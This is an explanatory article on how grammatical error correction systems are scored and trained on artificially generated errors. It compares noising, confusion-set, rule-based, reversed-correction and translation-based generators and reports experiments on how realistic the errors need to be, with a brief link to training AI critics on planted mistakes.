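# How realistic must artificial errors be? Evidence from grammatical error correction and what it suggests for training AI critics

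## What is grammatical error correction, and why is it trained on artificial errors?

Grammatical error correction (GEC) is the task of automatically finding and fixing errors in written text. Most research on it concerns people who write in a second language, usually English. A GEC system learns from pairs of sentences, one faulty and one corrected. Such pairs are scarce because people have to correct learners' writing by hand. So since the early 2000s, researchers have also made pairs by using a program to put errors into correct text and keeping the original as the correction. Leading GEC systems have trained on tens of millions of sentences containing these artificial errors.

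The errors a program generates differ from the ones learners make, and it is not obvious how much this matters. Researchers have tested it by changing particular features of the artificial errors and measuring how well the resulting system corrects real ones. AI critics, models trained to point out mistakes in another model's output, often learn from planted errors, which people or programs deliberately put into an answer or a piece of code. This raises the same question of whether planted errors must resemble the mistakes models make on their own.

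### Finding an error and fixing it

Much of the field's progress has come through shared tasks, competitions in which research teams build systems for one problem and the organisers score them on the same test. Two of these, CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019, supplied the tests that most later work uses. *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Travel by bus is exspensive, bored and annoying", corrected to "Travelling by bus is expensive, boring and annoying". A spellchecker would catch "exspensive" but not "bored", which is spelled correctly and is wrong only in this context. "Travel by bus" is arguably not an error, and similar disagreements occur throughout the data.

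Grammatical error correction also covers spelling, punctuation and badly chosen words, and the survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Qorib and colleagues, 2023) calls the name something of a misnomer. In practice an error is whatever the annotators of the standard collections marked as one. Most annotators followed a rule of minimal correction, changing as little as would make the text grammatical. For "I want explain to you some interesting part from my experience", a minimal correction inserts "to" and turns "part from" into "parts of". A fluent correction would also replace "explain to you" with "tell you about", which is what a native speaker would write. Large language models tend to correct for fluency, so they do worse on tests built for minimal correction. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tries to reduce such overcorrection through prompts and batching.

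Detecting an error and correcting it are separate tasks. In "I often look at TV", for example, the annotator replaced "look at" with "watch". A system that proposes "see" gets credit for detecting the error but not for correcting it. Detection is easier. Most teams at BEA-2019 scored about 12 to 17 points higher (out of 100) for detecting faulty words than for correcting them. Felice (2016), in *Artificial error generation for translation-based grammatical error correction*, points out that when the system is unsure, detection alone may help a learner more, since a hint to look again does less harm than a misleading correction.

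### How researchers score a system

A scorer compares the edits that a system proposes with those that a human annotator made. Precision (P) is the share of proposed corrections that are right. Recall (R) is the share of the errors that the system corrected. Suppose a text has 10 errors, and a system proposes 8 corrections, of which 6 are right. Precision is then 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. The F-score combines the two:

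F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The number β sets the balance between precision and recall. At β = 1 they count equally, and the system in the example scores 0.67. GEC research uses β = 0.5, which is usually described as weighting precision twice as much as recall. The system's score, F0.5, is then 1.25 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.71. If precision were 0.60 and recall 0.75, F0.5 would drop to 0.625. Papers usually multiply these scores by 100 and report them as points.

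The 2013 CoNLL competition used the balanced version. Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, switched to F0.5, arguing that users will accept a grammar checker only if its proposals are highly accurate, and that a missed error is less bad than a wrong correction. They give the example of a learner's sentence with three errors, which begins "There is no a doubt, tracking system has brought many benefits". A system that deletes only the stray "a" has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third. F0.5 rewards caution so strongly that this system scores 5/7, or 0.71, exactly the same as the system above that corrected 60% of the errors and got a quarter of its proposals wrong.

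Caution makes sense because most of what learners write is already right. Rozovskaya and Roth (2010), in *Training Paradigms for Correcting Errors in Grammar and Usage*, had native speakers correct essays by Chinese, Czech and Russian writers of English and looked at the articles ("a", "the", or none). Between 9.2% and 10.4% were wrong, depending on the writer's first language, so a program that changes nothing is right about 90% of the time. The best programs then available for choosing an article from the surrounding words alone were right 85 to 87% of the time, well above the 60 to 70% that comes from always guessing the most common option. But if such a program overwrote every article in a learner's essay, the essay would end up with more wrong articles than it had before.

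Rozovskaya and Roth also give a formula for what a system does to a text. If a share B of the words is wrong to begin with, the share wrong afterwards is

B × (P + R − 2PR) / P

which adds the errors the system missed to the new ones it introduced, assuming that every wrong proposal spoils a word that was right. With B = 0.10 and the precision and recall of the first example, the share of wrong words falls from 10% to 6%. A little algebra shows that the result is smaller than B only when precision is above one half, whatever the recall. Below that point a system makes the text worse, and higher recall just makes it worse faster. A cautious system helps only modestly: at a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.25, roughly what Rozovskaya and Roth estimate for an article corrector from 2006, accuracy rises from 90% to about 92%.

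All these scores also depend on the annotators. Many errors have several good corrections ("I like kiss you" can become "kissing" or "to kiss"), and a system loses credit if it picks one the annotator did not list. In CoNLL-2014, two native speakers independently corrected the same 50 essays, and one marked 2,397 errors while the other marked 3,331. Absolute scores probably understate how good systems are, and the difference between two systems on the same test is more informative than either score alone. Scores from different tests are not comparable because researchers score CoNLL-2014 with an older program, MaxMatch, and BEA-2019 with ERRANT, and the two count edits differently.

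### The corpora

Nearly every experiment uses the same few collections of real learner data, which is text that language learners wrote and people corrected. The First Certificate in English corpus (FCE) consists of exam answers by intermediate learners. NUCLE holds essays by students at the National University of Singapore who needed help with their English. Lang-8 comes from a website where learners correct one another, which makes it large and unreliable. W&I+LOCNESS combines texts that learners at every level submitted to Write & Improve, an online writing platform, with essays by British and American undergraduates. The native essays appear only in the development and test portions, and the test portion is the BEA-2019 test set. The sizes below come from the two competition papers, and the last column is the number of marked errors divided by the number of words.

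| Corpus | Use | Sentences | Words (with punctuation) | Marked errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCE | training, development and test | 33,236 | 531,416 | 9.9 |
| NUCLE | training | 57,151 | 1,161,567 | 3.8 |
| Lang-8 | training | 1,037,561 | 11,857,938 | 11.8 |
| W&I+LOCNESS | training | 34,308 | 628,720 | 10.1 |
| W&I+LOCNESS | development | 4,384 | 86,973 | 8.8 |
| BEA-2019 | test | 4,477 | 85,668 | five annotators |
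| CoNLL-2014 | test | 1,312 | 30,144 | 8.0 or 11.1, by annotator |

The CoNLL-2014 test set consists of 50 essays on two topics by 25 students at one university, while the BEA-2019 test set has 350 texts on about 50 topics by 334 writers from around the world. CoNLL-2014 has at least twice as many marked errors per word as NUCLE, its official training corpus, although both come from students at the same university. Some of that difference must come from the annotators, since the two who marked the test essays differed widely in their annotations.

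Researchers compare the kinds of error in different corpora using ERRANT, a program that lines up a faulty sentence with its correction, extracts the edits and sorts them into 25 main types, such as spelling, verb tense or determiner (words like "a", "the" and "this"). It also records whether a word was missing, unnecessary or needed replacing. Bryant and his co-organisers ran ERRANT on all the BEA-2019 training corpora and found that replacements made up roughly 60 to 65% of the errors in each. The proportions of error types varied much more. Punctuation accounts for 17.2% of the errors in the W&I+LOCNESS training data, 9.7% in FCE and 5.2% in NUCLE. Spelling ranges from 0.3% in NUCLE to 9.6% in FCE.

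### Why real data runs short

Modern GEC systems mostly treat the task as translation from faulty English into correct English. According to the survey by Bryant and colleagues, state-of-the-art neural models depend on millions or billions of words, while the largest good public corpora have only about 50,000 sentence pairs. FCE, NUCLE and W&I+LOCNESS together provide about 120,000 training sentences, and Lang-8 adds a million more of doubtful quality. The Cambridge Learner Corpus, which includes FCE, has about 29 million words but is proprietary. EFCamDat, collected from an online English school, is even larger, but its teachers sometimes left errors uncorrected to avoid discouraging students. Newer releases such as *The Write & Improve Corpus 2024*, which contains essays on 50 popular prompts, help somewhat. Other languages generally have less data. The standard Russian corpus has about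 5,000 training sentences and the Ukrainian one about 18,000.

The number of sentences overstates the supply of training examples, because most words in them are correct and some types of error are much rarer than others. The W&I+LOCNESS training data contains 63,683 marked errors. Going by ERRANT's percentages, about 1,400 of them concern subject-verb agreement, and only about 25 are wrongly inflected verbs such as "eated", which is too few for a network to learn much from.

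Correct text, by contrast, is available in almost any quantity, but Rozovskaya and Roth explain why it is not enough by itself. The word a writer chose is a valuable clue to the correct word, because it is usually right and, when it is wrong, tends to be wrong in a consistent way. In correct text, the writer's word is always right, so a system given that word as a clue during training would learn to change nothing. Adding errors to the text, either by simple rules or with a trained model, makes the clue informative again.

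### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Developers usually combine the two kinds of data in two stages. They pre-train a model on a large, easily produced set of correct text with artificial errors, then fine-tune it on a smaller, better set of real learner data. *A Comparative Study of Synthetic Data Generation Methods for Grammatical Error Correction* (White and Rozovskaya, 2020) describes how the two best teams at BEA-2019 did this. The winner, UEDIN-MS, pre-trained on 100 million sentences of news text with artificial errors, more than 800 times the number of carefully corrected training sentences in the public corpora, and then fine-tuned on all the learner data that the rules allowed. The runner-up, Kakao&Brain, pre-trained on 45 million. Their F0.5 scores were 69.47 and 69.00. In a separate track, teams could use no learner data beyond the 4,384 development sentences. UEDIN-MS replaced the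 learner corpora with filtered Wikipedia revisions and still scored 64.24, which would have beaten 14 of the 21 entries in the main track.

Opinions differ on whether artificial errors should stay in the training data during the second stage. *Refining Czech GEC* (2025) got its best results by dropping them from fine-tuning, whereas a 2019 recipe used two parts artificial to one part real. Training in two stages also makes it harder to test how much realism matters. Fine-tuning may correct problems that a model picked up from crude artificial errors, so a flaw in those errors that greatly hurts performance after pre-training alone may have little effect on the finished system.

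For English, large language models have made the first stage less necessary, because they have already been trained on enormous amounts of text. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) fine-tuned Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 without pre-training it on a large number of correction examples. It reached an F0.5 of 78.70 on the BEA-2019 test (precision 82.28, recall 67.03), nine points above the 2019 winner. Most of the experiments on artificial errors predate such models, but they remain useful evidence because researchers could vary the errors, hold much else fixed, and check the outcome against mistakes real people made.

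### What "realistic" can mean

The general argument for realism comes from learning theory. As Rozovskaya and Roth state it, training examples should resemble test examples as closely as possible. But an artificial error can resemble a learner's error in several ways, and a program can get one of them right and another badly wrong.

The simplest is the error rate, the share of words or sentences that contain an error. The corpora above have between about 4 and 12 marked errors per 100 words. Another is the type mix, the share of all errors that belongs to each type. A program that makes mostly spelling errors has a type mix unlike that of any of these corpora, even if it makes as many errors as learners do.

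Each type of error also has a confusion pattern, which is how likely each wrong form is to appear in place of a given right one. Where "the" was correct, the Czech writers in Rozovskaya and Roth's sample left the article out 14.4% of the time and wrote "a" only 0.9% of the time. A program that swaps articles at random would make both mistakes equally often. The pattern also varies with the writer's first language. Superfluous articles made up 57% of the article errors by Chinese writers and 41.5% of those by Russian writers. A program therefore can't imitate all learners with one pattern, and an error that is realistic for one group may be rare in another.

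Validity is a different property: whether an inserted change is actually wrong in its context. Suppose a program inserts "the" into "I like ice cream". The result, "I like the ice cream", is wrong if the writer means ice cream in general, but correct if the writer is comparing two desserts on a menu. In the second case, the training pair teaches the system to delete a correct word. This should be quite harmful because precision is important in this task, but only an experiment can show how harmful it is.

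Variety, finally, is how many different errors the program can produce. One of the first translation-based systems, from 2006, corrected errors in the use of just 14 nouns. CoNLL-2014 covered 28 types of error, including dangling modifiers and wrong collocations. Real errors also interact. In "Social network plays a role", changing "network" to "networks" means "plays" must become "play". A program that inserts one isolated error at a time would never produce such a case. Variety probably conflicts somewhat with validity, because the more freely a program alters sentences, the more often it will turn a correct sentence into another correct one.

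Competition results cannot show which of these properties matter. The BEA-2019 teams used different methods and source texts to make their artificial errors, and they also used different models and combined them in different ways. Bryant and colleagues concluded that nobody could say which method had worked best. There is also no agreed way to judge artificial errors by looking at them, so most researchers judge them by how well a system trained on them performs.

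## How are artificial errors made?

Methods for adding errors to correct text differ mainly in where the errors come from, which determines how much real learner data each method needs and which features of real errors it can copy.

*An Empirical Study of Incorporating Pseudo Data into Grammatical Error Correction* (Kiyono, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) shows what two methods produced from the sentence "The clip is mixed with images of Toronto streets during power failure". Those outputs are in the first and last rows of the table. The two middle rows were made by hand by applying published recipes to the same sentence, so they are only examples of what programs using those recipes could produce.

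| Method | Result | Learner data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random noising | The GAP is mixed GAP images si of The GAP streets large GAP power R failure place GAP | word frequencies |
| Spellchecker confusion sets | The clip its mixed with imagse of Toronto streets power failure. | an overall error rate |
| Reversed corrections and part-of-speech swaps | The clip is mixed to images of Toronto street during power failures. | a few thousand corrected sentences |
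| Back-translation | The clip is mix with images of Toronto streets during power failure. | a large corrected corpus |

### Random noising

The random method that Kiyono and colleagues tested goes through a sentence one token at a time. A token is a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a rarer word (their program splits "clip" into "cli" and "p"). For each token, the program draws one of four actions:

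- with probability 0.5, replace the token with a placeholder, shown as GAP in the table;
- with probability 0.15, delete it;
- with probability 0.15, keep it and insert a random token after it;
- with probability 0.2, leave it alone.

The example sentence has 14 tokens, counting the full stop. Corruption replaced five with gaps, deleted one, added a stray word such as "large" or "place" next to each of another five, and left only three unchanged.

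The program picks the stray tokens according to their frequency in the real training data, which is the only thing it takes from learners. On average it leaves 20% of the tokens unchanged, whereas learners get roughly 90% of words right and never write placeholders. Many of the gaps are also impossible to fill correctly. For example, nothing in the damaged sentence indicates that the streets were in Toronto, so a model can at best learn what sort of word belongs there. Training on such sentences is closer to practice in completing English sentences than in proofreading.

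*Noising and Denoising Natural Language* (Xie, Genthial and colleagues, 2018) used a milder version as a baseline. The program deleted and transposed characters and words, with probabilities set so that the total amount of change roughly matched that in real learner data. The resulting error rate is realistic, but most of the errors are kinds that people don't make.

### Spellchecker confusion sets

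A more selective program replaces a word only with words that resemble it. Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and Heafield built one for UEDIN-MS, the winner at BEA-2019, and describe it in *Neural Grammatical Error Correction Systems with Unsupervised Pre-training on Synthetic Data*. Spellcheckers normally suggest real words to replace misspellings, but they ran the open-source spellchecker Aspell on words that were already correct. Aspell ranks its suggestions by a combination of similarity in spelling and in sound, and they took the top 20 as the word's confusion set. The set for "is" includes "its", "us" and "IRS", and the one for "large" includes "larger", "lake" and "barge".

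The program then treats each sentence as follows:

1. It draws an error rate from a normal distribution with mean 0.15 and standard deviation 0.2, multiplies it by the length of the sentence and rounds the result to a whole number of words.
2. It picks that many words at random.
3. For each of them, it substitutes a random member of the confusion set with probability 0.7. With probability 0.1 each, it deletes the word, inserts a random word after it, or swaps it with the next word.
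4. It applies the same four operations to the characters in 10% of words.

The last step is there because confusion sets consist of real words, so substitution alone would produce almost no misspellings.

Grundkiewicz and colleagues chose the mean of 0.15 to resemble the share of wrong words in the BEA-2019 development set, which is the only information the method takes from learner data. They chose the standard deviation arbitrarily. With these values, about 23% of the draws fall below zero, and the program then presumably changes no words in the sentence, apart from adding spelling noise. A corrector therefore also trains on sentences that need little or no correction, which random noising at the settings above almost never produces.

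Some substitutions happen to look like grammatical errors. The set for "student" contains "students", and learners do confuse the two. But it also contains "strident", and the set for "walking" contains "whaling". The method reproduces learners' error rate but mostly not their pattern of confusions. Grundkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that the substitutions also don't depend on context, so the program is as likely to replace "is" with "its" in one sentence as in another. The mix of error types depends on the spellchecker's suggestions. When *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) used Aspell in this way on 10 million sentences from the Romanian Wikipedia, wrong word forms made up a much smaller share of the artificial errors than of the real ones. The method's great advantage is that it works for any language with an alphabet and a spellchecker.

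All these methods use the original text as the correction, and that text may contain errors of its own. In an example from Grundkiewicz and colleagues, the program turned a news sentence about monks and protesters into one containing "joining lands with the public band to fight for counrty the unity the guidance". The original has people who "come out the streets to joining hands", so training on this pair teaches a system that "to joining" is good English. The clip sentence also has a flaw, since most editors would want "a power failure". Developers can reduce the problem by choosing cleaner text. Kiyono and colleagues found only small differences between Wikipedia, Wikipedia in simple English and newswire as sources.

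### Hand-written rules

Before neural networks, researchers mostly wrote rules for particular errors. For example, one program from 2003 replaced or deleted articles. *Various Errors Improve Neural Grammatical Error Correction* (Koyama, Takamura and Okazaki, 2021) took this approach much further, with 188 small programs, or modules. Of these, 154 handle function words such as prepositions and pronouns, 19 handle spelling, punctuation and capital letters, and the rest cover inflection, word order, word choice and a few general operations.

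The module for "than", when it acts, deletes the word with probability 0.2 or replaces it with "to" (0.4), "from" (0.2), "over" (0.1) or "beyond" (0.1). The researchers chose these numbers by hand. A module for superfluous articles inserts "a", "an", "the" or occasionally "this" or "those", but only between a verb or preposition and a noun or adjective, or before a noun or adjective that opens a sentence. Rules like this make changes where a learner might plausibly make an error, but they don't guarantee that the result is wrong. In the clip sentence, the article module could insert "the" before "images", and "mixed with the images of Toronto streets" is correct English.

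The modules run one after another. For each sentence, a module first draws a threshold from its own distribution. Then, for every word it could change, it draws a number between 0 and 1 and makes the change if the number is below the threshold. In an example from Koyama and colleagues, the module for "to" has an average threshold of 0.05 but draws 0.2 for the sentence "I went to Tokyo". It then draws 0.1 for the word "to", which is below the threshold, so the sentence becomes "I went for Tokyo". The next module draws a threshold of 0.05 and a number of 0.9, and changes nothing. Because each module uses one threshold for the whole sentence, errors of the same type tend to cluster, somewhat as they would with a writer who has trouble with a particular point of grammar.

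The order of the modules matters. The preposition module runs before the spelling module, so "on" can become "for" and then "far". If the spelling module ran first, it might change "on" to "onn", and the preposition module would then replace "onn" with "for", losing the misspelling. Koyama and colleagues also generate new errors on each pass through the training text, so the model trains on different corrupted versions of the same sentence.

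Rules can produce many kinds of errors without a learner corpus, but someone has to know what learners get wrong and write the rules. The researchers estimate how common each type of error is and which wrong forms replace which correct ones.

### Learners' corrections applied backwards

A small corrected corpus can replace much of this guesswork. Choe, Ham and colleagues (2019), in *A Neural Grammatical Error Correction System Built On Better Pre-training*, describe the system that came second at BEA-2019. They object to random noising because learners make word-order errors less often than errors such as missing punctuation or the wrong noun number. Their second reason is that a learner who picks a wrong preposition usually picks another preposition, while a word drawn at random from the whole vocabulary is rarely a preposition.

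Their program first runs ERRANT on corrected learner sentences to collect every edit. It discards edits that occur fewer than four times and stores the rest in a dictionary that maps each correct word to the words learners wrote where it belonged. The entry for "for" includes "during", "in", "four" and "for", because learners usually used "for" correctly.

To damage a clean sentence, the program looks up each word in a dictionary. If the word has an entry, the program draws a replacement with probability 0.9, choosing each option in proportion to how often learners wrote it. Most draws return the original word, so most of the text stays intact despite the high probability. If learners wrote "for" correctly in 950 cases out of 1,000, this step would change about 4.5% of the instances of "for", slightly fewer than the 5% learners got wrong. The method therefore copies both the error rate and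 the confusion pattern of each common word.

Words that the dictionary step doesn't handle go through a cruder step based on parts of speech. The program can replace one preposition with another, change a noun between singular and plural, or change the form of a verb. White and Rozovskaya, who rebuilt the method, give the probability of such a change as 0.15 per word in the original system and list 0.10 among the settings for their own version. These changes add variety because they can introduce errors in nouns and verbs that never appeared in the learner sample. However, they aren't based on how often learners make each mistake, and some are harmless. In the table, changing "streets" to "street" creates an error, but "power failures" is at least as good as the original.

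The method needs little learner data. Choe and colleagues took their edits from the W&I training set in one version and from 3,000 sentences in another, and White and Rozovskaya used 2,000 sentences. Few edits occur four times in a small sample, so the dictionary contains only the most common errors. The method also ignores the surrounding words. An entry that lets "for" become "during" can turn "wait for me" into "wait during me", which a learner is unlikely to write.

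The published pseudocode also has no obvious way to insert an extra word, because it works by looking up each word of the correct sentence. Superfluous articles made up more than half of the article errors by Chinese writers in Rozovskaya and Roth's sample, and a generator of this kind would fail to produce most of them.

In *Learning to combine Grammatical Error Corrections*, Kantor, Katz and colleagues (2019) explicitly handle corrections that removed a word. Their program adds the removed word to a correct sentence, but in a random position, so it could produce "The clip the is mixed", which is not where learners tend to put extra articles. The program also works in a different order. It first draws the number of errors for a sentence from the distribution in the W&I+LOCNESS training data, then draws that many specific corrections according to their frequency. It then searches the clean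 text for sentences in which it can reverse all of them, and picks one at random. The number of errors per sentence and the mix of errors therefore follow the learner data closely.

Reversed corrections remain popular when researchers need to control the errors. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) adapted the method of Choe and colleagues to put errors into prompts for language models, because that method let the type, position and frequency of the errors be set separately.

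### Back-translation

All the programs so far follow a procedure that somebody wrote. In back-translation, a neural network learns to make errors from a corpus of learner sentences and their corrections. The developer trains it to turn the corrected sentences into the faulty ones, and it can then put errors into any amount of clean text. Xie and colleagues trained their network on 1.3 million sentence pairs, mostly from Lang-8, and ran it on about a million sentences from the *New York Times*. The name comes from machine translation, where researchers use the same technique to obtain more sentence pairs.

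Because the model reads the whole sentence, it can make errors that depend on context or involve several words. Kiyono and colleagues show one output that begins "At institute, She introduced tissue culture method that she learned in U.S." It leaves out "the" twice, makes "methods" singular and changes "had learned" to "learned". Learners make all of these errors. In principle, this method can copy every feature of the real data, including the mix of error types and the way errors interact. It also copies the corpus's faults, which are considerable in Lang-8.

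The drawback is that training the reversed model takes a lot of real data. Choe and colleagues point out that this data is missing in the situations where artificial errors would help most.

Beam search, the standard way to choose a translation model's output, works well when the goal is the single best translation, but it makes the reversed model produce too few errors. A translation model produces a sentence step by step, assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Beam search keeps a handful of the most probable partial sentences, extends each by one step, and again keeps only the most probable.

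A search for the most probable learner version of a correct sentence can return the sentence unchanged, even when most learners would make an error. Suppose a learner has a 10% chance of getting each word of a 12-word sentence wrong, independently of the others, and no particular wrong form has a probability above 2%. The chance that the whole sentence is correct is 0.9¹², or about 28%, so about 72% of learners' versions contain at least one error. But those versions are spread over many different faulty sentences. The most probable one has a single wrong word and a probability of at most 0.9¹¹ × 0.02, or about 0.6%. The correct sentence is therefore at least 45 times as probable as any faulty one.

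Xie and colleagues call this the one-to-many problem. They found that the outputs of plain beam search contained far fewer changes than real learner sentences. The remaining errors will tend to be the most predictable, since a mistake can beat the correct form only if learners make it more often than not. In experiments by Kiyono and colleagues, a corrector trained with such data performed worse than one trained without artificial data.

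Xie and colleagues tried three ways of disturbing the search, each of which adds a penalty to the score of some partial sentences at every step:

- A rank penalty grows with a candidate's position among the continuations of the same partial sentence. This favours variety between different beginnings, but the most probable continuation gets the smallest penalty. If the model is very confident, as it usually is when it copies a correct word, the correct version still wins.
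- A top penalty applies only to the most probable candidate on the beam.
- A random penalty applies to every candidate. Its size is r × β, where r is a random number between 0 and 1 and β is a constant that sets the strength of the noise.

They illustrate the random penalty with "How are you". Ordinary search returns the sentence unchanged. If "are" gets a large penalty and "is" a small one, "How is" ranks above "How are", and the output becomes "How is you" or "How is he".

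Kiyono and colleagues used the random penalty with β = 6, which makes 6 the largest possible penalty. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so, assuming natural logarithms, a penalty of 6 makes a candidate about 400 times less probable. In the calculation above, the correct word is 45 times as probable as its closest rival, a gap of 3.8 on the logarithmic scale. If those are the only two candidates and each gets its own random penalty, the wrong word is chosen about 7% of the time. A word 1,000 times less probable than the correct one is never chosen over it, because the gap of 6.9 exceeds the largest possible penalty. The penalty therefore mostly promotes errors to which the model already gives a fairly high probability, so the output still looks like something a learner might write. The developer can also adjust the error rate by changing β.

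Sampling is a simpler solution because it needs no extra penalty. The program draws each word at random according to the probabilities that the model assigns. If the model gives wrong forms a total probability of 10%, about 10% of the draws will be wrong, and rare errors will appear about as often as the model predicts. The error rate therefore follows from the training data. Kiyono and colleagues also tried sampling and found it about as useful as the random penalty.

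Neither solution ensures that the output contains an error. In two of the samples that Xie and colleagues print, the model turned "After I practiced, I could play the song perfectly" into "When I tried that, I could play the song perfectly", and "Day after day, I get up at 8 o'clock" into "I got up at 8 o'clock day after day". Both outputs reword the original without introducing an error. The model probably learned this from Lang-8, where volunteers often rephrase a sentence when they correct it. Some researchers keep an output only if a language model assigns it a lower probability than the original, assuming that a real error makes a sentence less probable. Later generators also let the developer choose the type of error.

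### Round-trip translation

Errors can also come from ordinary translation systems, without a learner corpus. In *Corpora Generation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2019), Lichtarge, Alberti and colleagues translated sentences from the English Wikipedia into French, German, Japanese or Russian and back again. They used the back-translated sentence as the faulty version and the original as its correction. This gave them 176 million pairs, more than a hundred times the size of Lang-8.

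The result of round-trip translation depends on the intermediate language. In one example, the sentence "He is not so tolerant of the shortcomings of those outside his family" was translated into German and back, which produced "tolerant to the defects of the outside of his family". This resembles a learner's English. Translating through French only replaced "shortcomings" with "weaknesses", which isn't an error, and translating through Japanese left the sentence unchanged. In another example, translating through French changed "its" to "his" in "makes its second and final appearance". A French speaker could easily make the same mistake, because French possessives don't distinguish between "his" and "its".

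Translation systems rarely misspell words, and they don't confuse "your" with "you're" or write "should of". Lichtarge and colleagues therefore damaged the translations further. They inserted, deleted or transposed characters at a combined rate of 0.5% per character, enough to put a typing error into about a quarter of 60-character sentences. They also collected short edits from Wikipedia's revision history and applied them backwards, with the probability

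P(original | revised) = C(original, revised) / C(revised)

where C is the number of times a phrase or a pair of phrases occurs. If editors had changed "should of" to "should have" 50 times, and "should have" occurred 10,000 times in the revised text, the program would write "should of" in 0.5% of cases. This is the same idea as the dictionary of Choe and colleagues, except that the errors come from Wikipedia's contributors, many of whom are native speakers.

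Round-trip translation therefore copies the confusion pattern only for these added errors. The other errors depend on the translation system's weaknesses, and it is unknown how much these overlap with learners' weaknesses. Validity is a serious problem because a good translation system often returns a correct paraphrase, and the better the system, the fewer usable errors it will make.

Sjöblom, Creutz and Vahtola (2021), in *Grammatical Error Generation Based on Translated Fragments*, generated errors by giving a good translation system only a few words at a time. They started with sentences in 13 languages that already had English translations, cut each foreign sentence into fragments of about three words, translated each fragment separately and joined the results. Without the surrounding context, the system tends to translate literally, as a learner who thinks in another language might.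 One German sentence became "During you unconscious in Hospital the doctors with the Test results to Daniel came", which keeps the German word order and capital letters. The existing translation, which begins "While you were unconscious in the hospital", served as the correction.

Many of the joined sentences were worse than anything a learner would write. To make them more realistic, Sjöblom and colleagues classified each edit together with what comes directly before and after it, such as inserting a modal verb between a pronoun and a verb. They compared how often each kind of edit occurred in their sentences and in corrected learner texts, then discarded 60% of the sentences, preferring to keep those whose edits were typical of learners. Their method therefore needs a sample of learner data for the filter, although the translation system doesn't use it.

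Developers often combine methods, since each fails to produce some errors that another can. For their final system, Kiyono and colleagues added random typing errors to back-translated sentences. *RoLegalGEC* (2026), a collection of Romanian legal text with artificial errors, uses random noise for some types of error, confusion lists for others, and a large language model for the rest.

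## Does it help to copy the particular mistakes learners make?

Several of the methods above try to reproduce learners' confusions. Experiments suggest that this usually improves a corrector slightly. The clearest evidence comes from systems that were given learners' confusions directly and trained on text without errors. Experiments with inserted errors are harder to interpret, because the data sets also differed in how many errors they contained and how many of the inserted changes were actually wrong.

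### Confusion matrices

A confusion matrix is a confusion pattern set out as a table, with a row for each correct word. Rozovskaya, Roth and Sammons (2017), in *Adapting to Learner Errors with Minimal Supervision*, built one for the 12 most common English prepositions from the training part of FCE, the corpus of exam answers. That part contains 32,699 prepositions, of which 2,936 (9%) are wrong. Here is a portion of the matrix, in per cent:

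| Correct word | wrote "on" | wrote "in" | wrote "at" | wrote "for" | wrote "to" | wrote "of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 85.2 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| in | 4.0 | 92.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| at | 1.1 | 7.6 | 88.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| for | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 93.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| of | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 97.4 |

When the correct preposition is "on", learners write "on" 85.2% of the time and "in" 7.6% of the time. "In" accounts for about half of their mistakes here, and they write it 38 times as often as "by". A program that replaced "on" with one of the other 11 prepositions at random would choose "in" one time in 11.

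A program can copy the pattern by changing each "on" in correct text to "in" with probability 0.076, and using the other probabilities in the row the same way. The dictionary of Choe and colleagues works in much the same way.

A corrector has to infer the right word from what the learner wrote, so it needs the probabilities in the opposite direction, which can be very different. When "in" is right, learners write "on" only 4% of the time. But "in" is more than three times as common as "on", so when a learner has written "on", the right word is "in" 13.9% of the time. A corrector trained on artificial errors will learn this figure only if the clean text also contains the two prepositions in roughly the proportions that learners need them.

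The matrix takes little data to estimate because there are few possible confusions. Three choices of article allow only six and 12 prepositions allow 132, whereas each preposition can be correct in a practically endless number of contexts. Researchers still use such counts. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, the 2026 study that put errors into prompts, chose among errors of tense, form and agreement by how common each is in learner corpora.

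### Article errors in Wikipedia text

Early programs mostly ignored learners' frequencies. One for Swedish put an agreement error into every sentence. In 2010 Rozovskaya and Roth tested whether statistics from real learners would do better. They put article errors into text from the English Wikipedia in four ways, counting the absence of an article as one of three choices:

- Uniform errors. The program replaces each article with a different one at random, with a fixed probability between 5% and 18%.
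- Learners' proportions. It changes articles until the text contains "a", "the" and no article about as often as learners' essays do. "The" makes up 29.1% of cases in Wikipedia but only 22.9% in essays by Czech writers.
- Corrected proportions. It does the same with the proportions found in the essays after native speakers had corrected them.
- Confusion pattern. It applies the confusion matrix of one group of writers.

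The learners' proportions and the corrected ones turned out to be so similar that Rozovskaya and Roth reported a single result for both.

The corrector was a classifier that chose an article based on the three words on either side and their parts of speech. Only the versions trained on errors could learn from the writer's article, but the version trained on clean text kept that article unless it was confident enough in another. Each result averages three training runs on two million examples. The table gives the percentage of articles that were right after correction.

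| Training text | Chinese writers | Czech writers | Russian writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction at all | 92.03 | 90.88 | 90.03 |
| Clean text | 91.85 | 91.82 | 90.62 |
| Uniform errors | 92.57 | 92.22 | 91.25 |
| Learners' or corrected proportions | 92.67 | 92.00 | 91.52 |
| Confusion pattern | 92.31 | 92.15 | 91.63 |

Every version trained on errors did better than the version trained on clean text, and the clean-text version made the Chinese writers' essays slightly worse. Compared with the clean-text version, the best version for each group left 10.1% fewer wrong articles in the Chinese writers' essays, 4.9% fewer in the Czech writers' and 10.8% fewer in the Russian writers'.

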